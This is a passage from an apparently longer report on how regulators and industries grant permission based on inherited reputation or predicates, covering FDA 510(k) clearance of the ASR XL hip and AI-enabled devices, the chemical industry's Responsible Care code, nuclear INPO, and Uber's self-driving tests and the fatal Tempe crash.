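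Two months after the American clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported a high revision rate for the ASR XL. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, along with a related hip resurfacing product. The recall followed new figures from the registry for England and Wales, which showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients and 12% of resurfacing patients needed revision within five years, according to Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010). The ASR XL's rate was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined.

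Some hospitals later saw worse results. *Minimum 5-Year Follow-up of Articular Surface Replacement Acetabular Components* reported a failure rate approaching 34.4% at five years. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 hips in China for an average of about seven years, and 18 needed revision. Series from single hospitals are small and their patients may be unusual, so the registry figure is a better guide to the typical patient's risk.

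Ardaugh and colleagues think a trial might have kept the ASR XL hip off the market, because the Australian data showed the difference from conventional hips after only nine months. At the British five-year revision rates of 13% for ASR XL patients and 3% for other patients, a five-year trial with about 110 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There would be far fewer revisions within one year. If the rates by then were 3% and 1%, a trial would need about 760 people in each group. A small, short trial could easily have missed the problem, while a national registry found it quickly once patients had the implant.

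The FDA responded slowly. In May 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In January 2013 it proposed requiring premarket approval, and it issued the final order in February 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The order took effect that May, 40 years after the law that made the exception temporary. Since then the FDA has listed no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the US market.

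DePuy's hip is a clear case of inherited permission. Its oldest predicates had failed in patients, but their legal status still supported its clearance, so DePuy was not relying on a leader's good safety record. A generic drug maker's permission has a better basis, because it at least rests on trials of the original drug.

Other product families have similar ancestors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, and six had no summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details or results, and none contained clinical data.

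### Do recalled predicates lead to more recalls?

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Thirteen of the 80 were class III devices.

The 71% figure that critics of 510(k) often cite doesn't account for how many devices the route cleared. The FDA cleared about 12,000 submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, so a large share of recalls would have come from that route even if it worked well. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices and calculated recall rates. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), devices with premarket approval were 2.7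 times as likely to face a recall at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk one.

That doesn't show that premarket approval is the weaker test. The FDA reserves it mostly for devices that can kill when they fail, so their recalls will tend to be more serious however well the devices were tested. To compare the two routes fairly, researchers would need similar devices that had gone through each.

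Two studies published together in January 2023 avoided the problem by comparing 510(k) devices with one another. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues started with 156 devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. (A class I recall is the most serious kind, although a class I device is the least risky.) They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

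In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), Everhart and colleagues used software to extract the predicates cited for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had been subject to a class I or class II recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1% of the devices were in the first group, so the confidence interval was wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points. The effect is much smaller than the one Kadakia and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Everhart's team also counted less serious recalls.

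Both results are consistent with faulty designs passing from one device to the next, but also with some kinds of product being hard to make safely, so that earlier and later devices both get recalled. Matching makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out. A recalled device can also be a sensible predicate when the new one corrects its fault. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore probably prevent fewer recalls than the factor of 6.4 suggests.

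In an analysis they called exploratory, Everhart and colleagues also found that devices citing more predicates had slightly more recalls, as one might expect from the hip example. But devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. There has been more time to discover an older predicate's faults, though it may be a poor model for a modern device.

Full premarket review also has limits. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. According to RAPS, they found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews did not predict serious recalls. They concluded that regulators also need strong surveillance after a device goes on sale.

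### Calls to replace 510(k)

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) process. In July 2011 the institute concluded that the process could not assure safety and effectiveness, because it compared new devices with old ones, most of which had never been reviewed for either. It recommended that the FDA design a new process, combining review before sale with monitoring afterward, instead of trying to repair the existing one.

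The FDA replied that it did not want to abolish 510(k) but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, dismissed the report and argued that the institute was proposing to replace a working system with an unspecified one. That was a fair complaint about the recommendation, but it did not address the criticism of the test. The industry spent $33.3 million on lobbying in 2011, and 107 of its lobbyists in the second half of the year had previously worked for the federal government, according to Public Citizen. In 2012 Congress passed a law on drugs and devices that kept 510(k).

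Some of the trouble lay outside the FDA's control. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran its device center, said in February 2012 that the law required it to accept a withdrawn device as a predicate if neither the agency nor a court had ordered the withdrawal. A decade later, Kadakia's team told ScienceBlog that the fault was in the law and that only Congress could correct it.

In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, advising makers to choose predicates that were cleared using well-established methods, that perform at least as well as expected, and that have no unresolved safety problems and no design-related recall. A companion draft covered when makers should supply clinical data. The advice on predicates would probably have steered DePuy away from the oldest devices in its chain of predicates, if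 anyone had looked that far back. But makers could ignore the advice even after the FDA finished it, and in early 2026 it was still on what the FDA calls its "Under Construction List".

### Precertification, or judging the firm

Software is also hard to review this way, because developers may update a product every few weeks and a new review each time would take longer than the update. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, which is the nearest precedent for licensing a developer on its reputation. The pilot explored appraising the company first. A company with a strong record could then get a lighter review for its products, or in some cases none, provided that it monitored how they worked in real use.

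The FDA chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more people or companies identical questions, as a footnote in the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains.

Johnson & Johnson, which was on the list, also owned DePuy. The people who wrote Johnson & Johnson's medical software had presumably had nothing to do with the hip, so the FDA could learn little about either group from the company's reputation. The agency would have had to decide which part of a large company it was certifying.

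FDA staff visited the companies or interviewed them remotely, talking to engineers, security staff, clinical specialists, customer service and human resources. They wanted to measure what the agency called a "culture of quality and organizational excellence", under principles that included patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. From the visits, public comments and published research they collected 250 possible indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories:

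- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and whether users kept using the product
- regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work
- releases
- rollbacks, when a developer withdraws an update
- services
- security

They also distinguished levels of maturity. A company at the lowest level could show that it followed its written procedures. A more mature company could show that it collected safety data, and the most mature could point to specific times when that data had led it to improve a device or process. This is a sensible way to look for conduct-dependent safety, because a company can buy a procedures manual much more easily than it can invent a history of acting on evidence of problems.

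The FDA never turned these observations into a usable score. It had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the method too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. When reviewers tried using the appraisals in place of some of the usual paperwork, they could work with either a bare statement that the firm was certified or a full report, but medium-length summaries "prompted more questions than they answered".

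The pilot also could not show that the appraisals predicted safety. The FDA stated as a premise that good development processes produce safe software. Every product in the tests still went through the ordinary review, so the pilot did not show how products admitted on a firm's reputation would have performed. It could not show whether an appraisal would catch a weak company either, because all nine participants were volunteers and a weak company has little reason to invite the FDA in.

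The FDA concluded that an appraisal could cover how a company develops software, and that reviewers could use those findings for several of its products. But the appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency said it needed more work before it could tell which ones would need only an appraisal.

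For the pilot, the FDA used De Novo classification, a route for low-risk and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. When the FDA accepts such a device, it creates a new category and sets special controls, the rules that devices in the category must meet. Other makers can then use the device as a predicate and enter through 510(k) under the same rules. If the FDA had written lighter rules because it trusted a participant's engineering, any company with a substantially equivalent product could have used them, even if the FDA had never appraised that company. The agency acknowledged that it could not limit the resulting classifications to the pilot's participants.

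In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and said the approach was not practical under existing law, which classifies devices rather than firms. The agency also could not compel participants to hand over information that the law did not already require. Participants had volunteered a good deal of information, but in forms that were hard to compare. The FDA asked for new powers to supplement the existing routes, including continuing access to data on how firms and their products performed.

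### AI-enabled devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024, three-quarters of them for radiology. The FDA had cleared 97.1% through the old 510(k) system. Just over half had a reported clinical performance study, 24.1% were explicitly reported to have had none, and the rest had no information either way. Only 12 of the 505 reported studies were randomized, although half had no description of their design.

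Resemblance is a particularly poor guide here. Two programs can look for the same disease on the same kind of scan and have similar technical descriptions, but they may make different mistakes if their developers trained them on images from different hospitals. The predicate's accuracy is then weak evidence of the new program's accuracy.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 950 devices they studied, 60 were recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices generally.

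Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, taking more of the devices' characteristics into account.

| AI-enabled devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Did not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
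| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but most of the gap disappeared after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Whether a product included hardware mattered much more than whether it had a study. Only 43 devices were recalled, too few to show how much a study protects patients. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model for predicting recalls, the number of patients in a device's trials was the most influential factor, but its developers used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled, so this is not independent confirmation.

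Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors press such companies to launch early. Large companies may also sell more units and be better at finding faults, so some of their recalls could be a sign of care. A regulator can't assume that a well-known company's AI products will need fewer recalls.

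Generative AI is even harder to compare with a predicate because it can produce open-ended text instead of a single measurement. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of devices that use it, test them before sale and monitor them afterward. One idea is to require some of them to demonstrate competence at their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A maker would then have to show what its own product can do, even if it resembled an earlier device. RAPS reported in *GenAI* that the agency had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely differing advice.

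## Responsible Care and the chemical firms that joined it

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Share prices also fell at other chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to improve its reputation.

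In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified a code called Responsible Care. Membership offered companies public trust and perhaps a way to avoid new regulation. Unlike a device clearance, it was not legally required to sell products.

The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, and it required all of them to adopt Responsible Care. *Voluntary Codes* notes that many associations abroad did not make it compulsory. Members accepted ten principles and six codes of practice, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with neighbors. The codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company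 could comply with a reduction as small as using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Who gains from a shared reputation

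Suppose, using invented numbers, that cleaning up a plant costs its owner $1 million and makes the whole industry's reputation worth $8 million more. A company that receives a fifth of that benefit gains $1.6 million and comes out ahead even if nobody else cleans up, while a company that receives 1% gains only $80,000 and does better by leaving the work to others. Large chemical companies such as DuPont therefore had reason to organize the program and to stay in it when others did little.

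A careless company has different reasons to join. After an accident, it can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practices. Membership also makes it look as careful as DuPont. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", which works only while outsiders find it hard to judge each member's conduct. A very clean company may prefer to stay out. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) calls such companies loners and suggests that joining could have harmed their reputations.

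Drug makers have also had disasters, but they had no plans for a code of this kind, according to Jennifer Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. Nash, who studies trade associations, thinks this is because patients can feel a medicine working. Chemical companies sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents but seldom notices their products.

### What King and Lenox measured

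Andrew King and Michael Lenox, then both at New York University's business school, compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies in a study published in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

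A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They based the weights on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. This is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively mild ones, so a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much.

They also had to allow for the fact that big plants emit more than small ones and that some products are dirtier to make. For each narrow sector of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of size s, based on its number of employees:

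expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale. A positive score meant the plant polluted more than similar plants. The researchers then averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

Companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they were larger, more specialized in chemicals or better known (measured by asking business students which names and brands they recognized). Companies in dirtier sectors were also more likely to be members, as were those that polluted more than others in their own sector. There was little sign that the membership was getting worse, since the companies that joined or left after 1990 resembled the existing members.

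Members also improved more slowly. Each year, their scores fell 0.045 standard deviations less than those of comparable non-members (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.07). This gap could have reflected lasting differences between the companies, so King and Lenox ran a second analysis that compared each company only with itself over time. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

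The industry's total emissions fell by almost half over the decade. After 1989 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier, or they may already have made the easy reductions. The database also doesn't cover how a company deals with its neighbors or supervises its distributors, and an earlier study of 16 companies found that members had changed most in these areas. The results are much better evidence that membership didn't speed up pollution cuts than that it slowed them.

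### More pollution, fewer accidents

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the program's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. A company joins with all its plants or none. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They used such pressures on a company's other plants to predict a plant's membership, then compared pollution at plants whose predicted membership differed.

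In their published paper, they used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of progress. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that a cleaner process developed at one plant does not quickly spread to the company's others. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but this work shows little if any sign that members cut pollution faster.

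The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15% if the starting rate were the same. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

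Both findings can be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns a safer method at an association meeting has good reason to use it. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company. The accident result counts in the program's favor, and it means that members' poor record on pollution is not a reliable guide to their conduct in general.

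These studies show that companies with worse pollution records belonged to the same program as Dow and DuPont and could use its name. They thus inherited a reputation, but any permission that came with it was informal. None of the studies shows that membership won a company a permit or spared it an inspection.

### Expulsion and outside audits

Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarizes it, dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programs that did not attract dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Lenox and Nash suspected that the threat of expulsion deterred dirtier companies, but four programs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as what each industry's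 customers wanted.

Chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals, had one of the stricter programs. Nash reports that their association ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing a check of their written policies. After it began requiring on-site audits in 1998, it ended the memberships of nine more for refusing them. It would not publish the companies' names, so customers and neighbors could not learn who had left. The manufacturers' association said it had never expelled anyone, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to do better.

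The manufacturers had added checks in the mid-1990s, but these were optional visits by a team of industry managers and selected outsiders. The team checked whether a company had a plan for chemical spills, for example, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

Responsible Care required members to share their safety and environmental policies with the public. Activists tested whether they did, much as researchers later scored AI companies on their promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 members' facilities and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter were willing and able to give the information, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

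In June 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer did much to distinguish a company from its competitors. When critics cited King and Lenox's results that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added an externally verified security program (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in improving the program.

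Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. Auditors visited headquarters and individual plants to check whether a company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but no rule limited how much it could emit (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

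Later studies compared the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggested that members had already made the safety improvements that were in their own interest. That explanation fits the emissions result less well, since members had more room to improve there.

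### Why nuclear operators could discipline each other

The American nuclear industry had its own disaster in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO rates each plant, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more for insurance even if the plant never has an accident.

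INPO could also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Joseph Rees, who studied the industry in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, which the commission could then inspect itself, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical distributors from 1998 | Chemical manufacturers before 2002 |
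|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | INPO teams that include other utilities' staff | Outside auditors | The members themselves, with optional peer visits |
| What follows a poor result | A low rating and possibly higher premiums | A year to correct the faults, then another audit at the company's expense | Offers of help and pressure from other members |
| Last resort | INPO tells the regulator, which can close the plant | The association ends the membership | Expulsion, never used |

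Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. This is plausible but hard to test, because nearly every company in the industry joined at once, leaving no similar non-members for comparison. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

Chemical companies had the same basic motive as the utilities, since one company's accident could hurt them all. But there were far more of them, and they competed for customers, whereas regulation shielded utilities from much competition. Antitrust law limited the penalties that chemical companies could impose on one another, and a company that disliked the association's demands could resign and go on making chemicals. The government published each plant's emissions, so information was easier to get than in most industries, but the association had no inspector who would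 report a bad member to someone able to punish it.

Manufacturers did have this kind of power over their distributors, because they could stop supplying them. All 16 companies in the earlier study had begun auditing their distributors, and several had dropped those that fell short. Nash thinks the distributors adopted strict audits of their own largely to satisfy these suppliers. A manufacturer could not put the same pressure on a careless competitor, because the competitor did not need its business.

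## Uber's test cars in Arizona, 2015–2020

A company that wanted to test self-driving cars in Arizona did not have to complete even the yearly self-assessment required of chemical companies in Responsible Care.

On August 25, 2015, Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order directing state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars on public roads. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, someone with a driver's license had to monitor each car on the company's behalf. The state's transportation department could add rules, but the order did not direct it to require applications. Ducey had Uber in mind as well as the wider industry. Automotive Fleet's *Uber to Develop Self-Driving Vehicles in Ariz* (2015) reported the order as part of a research partnership between Uber and the University of Arizona, which would house the company's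 mapping vehicles.

The order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee of officials and university staff to advise agencies on how best to advance testing. One member, Kevin Biesty of the transportation department, said the committee was looking for regulations to remove, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*. ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018) found that the committee first met in August 2016, for 42 minutes, to see a slide presentation and hear public comments. It met again that October but kept no minutes, and it did not meet in 2017. The governor's office replied that the committee had done its job by reviewing the order and some federal guidelines, which was fair because nobody had asked it to check any company's cars.

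Uber expanded in Arizona after a dispute with California. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit, according to a news story that techyes republished. A permit would have required Uber to train its operators, test first under controlled conditions, and report crashes and how often people had to take over from the software. On December 22, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) welcomed the company and called Arizona ideal for such tests, partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required".

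Within a few months, people in Tempe could hail an Uber test car, with two of the company's engineers in the front seats. The Phoenix area became Uber's main testing ground. An internal document listed the weather and a "favorable regulatory environment" as reasons, according to New York Times reporting reposted in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

### Miles per intervention

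When a test car's software can't handle a situation, the person at the wheel takes over. Developers count these interventions, called disengagements. In 2018, the average distance between them was the only measure outsiders could use to compare companies. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, and Cruise, whose permits California suspended in 2023, had to report their disengagements to the state. Uber's Arizona figures became public only through leaks.

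| Company | Where and when | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Two Arizona routes, one week in March 2017 | About 0.7 and 1.3 |
| Uber | Arizona, early 2018 | Struggling to reach a target of 13 |
| Cruise | California, December 2016 to November 2017 | 1,214 |
| Waymo | California, December 2016 to November 2017 | 5,596 |

BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* gives the 2017 figures for Uber. 12News reported the 13-mile target, which comes from company documents that the New York Times obtained. Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) gives the other two figures.

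Uber and Waymo counted different things, so the figures that make Waymo look more than 400 times better are not directly comparable. Uber tracked all interventions and, separately, those that avoided a dangerous situation, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Google's report for 2016 listed 124 disengagements, a rate of 0.2 per thousand miles, but left out "many thousands" that the company considered routine. If there were 5,000 in all, Google's cars would have averaged about 124 miles between disengagements, roughly ten times Uber's target. Waymo would still have been well ahead, but nobody outside the companies could have known by how much.

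A car on a quiet suburban street will need less help than one downtown, and Consumer Watchdog points out that California's reports did not measure the complexity of the testing. A company can also improve its takeover figures by letting the software carry on in riskier situations, while a cautious company that tells its operators to take over early will look worse.

Still, the figure was useful for judging Uber against its own target. A regulator who knew that the cars needed help about every 13 miles could have asked what the people inside were doing. Arizona's regulators never saw the data because the state did not require companies to report it, as Splinter's *Former Uber-Loving Governor Bans Their Self-Driving Car Tests After Fatal Crash* noted.

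### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

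| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
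| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors had therefore detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. If it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would follow the lane.

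Uber also had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians routinely.

Even after the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no warning during that second, in which it traveled about 60 feet. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

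Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British testing organization, Thatcham Research, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before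 hitting it.

That left the operator. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying a new tablet made the recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber did this despite safety concerns.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

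People are bad at supervising a machine that usually works, and they get worse as the machine improves. The crash happened on an 11.2-mile test loop, so even at Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention, an operator would have had to intervene only about once per loop. This operator had completed the loop 73 times, and the car drove well enough for her attention to wander even though it still needed her supervision.

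### What a check of Uber would have found

Uber's crash record before that night would not have alarmed many regulators. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of these, and a pedestrian had vandalized it in two. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip was a full loop. By the rule of three, that distance without a death would rule out only rates above about 5.4 deaths per million miles, nearly 500 times the 2013 rate for American drivers.

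A regulator would have learned much more from the company's working practices. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and they dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in Tempe. Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

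The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their inattention, all because of an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

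Ducey had signed a second executive order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required a company that wanted to run a car with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state such as a full stop if the software failed, and satisfied the registration, licensing and insurance rules. The company could send this up to 60 days after it began testing, and the department had no process for checking whether it was true. Uber sent no statement because companies with an operator in the car did not have to.

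### Voluntary safety reports

The federal government also left companies to judge their own testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, but it had none for automated driving. In 2016 it proposed that developers write safety self-assessments and suggested that these might later become mandatory. Its 2017 policy listed 12 topics for the assessments to cover, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how the car detects and responds to objects, but gave little detail on how to handle any of these topics well. Filing was voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject the assessments.

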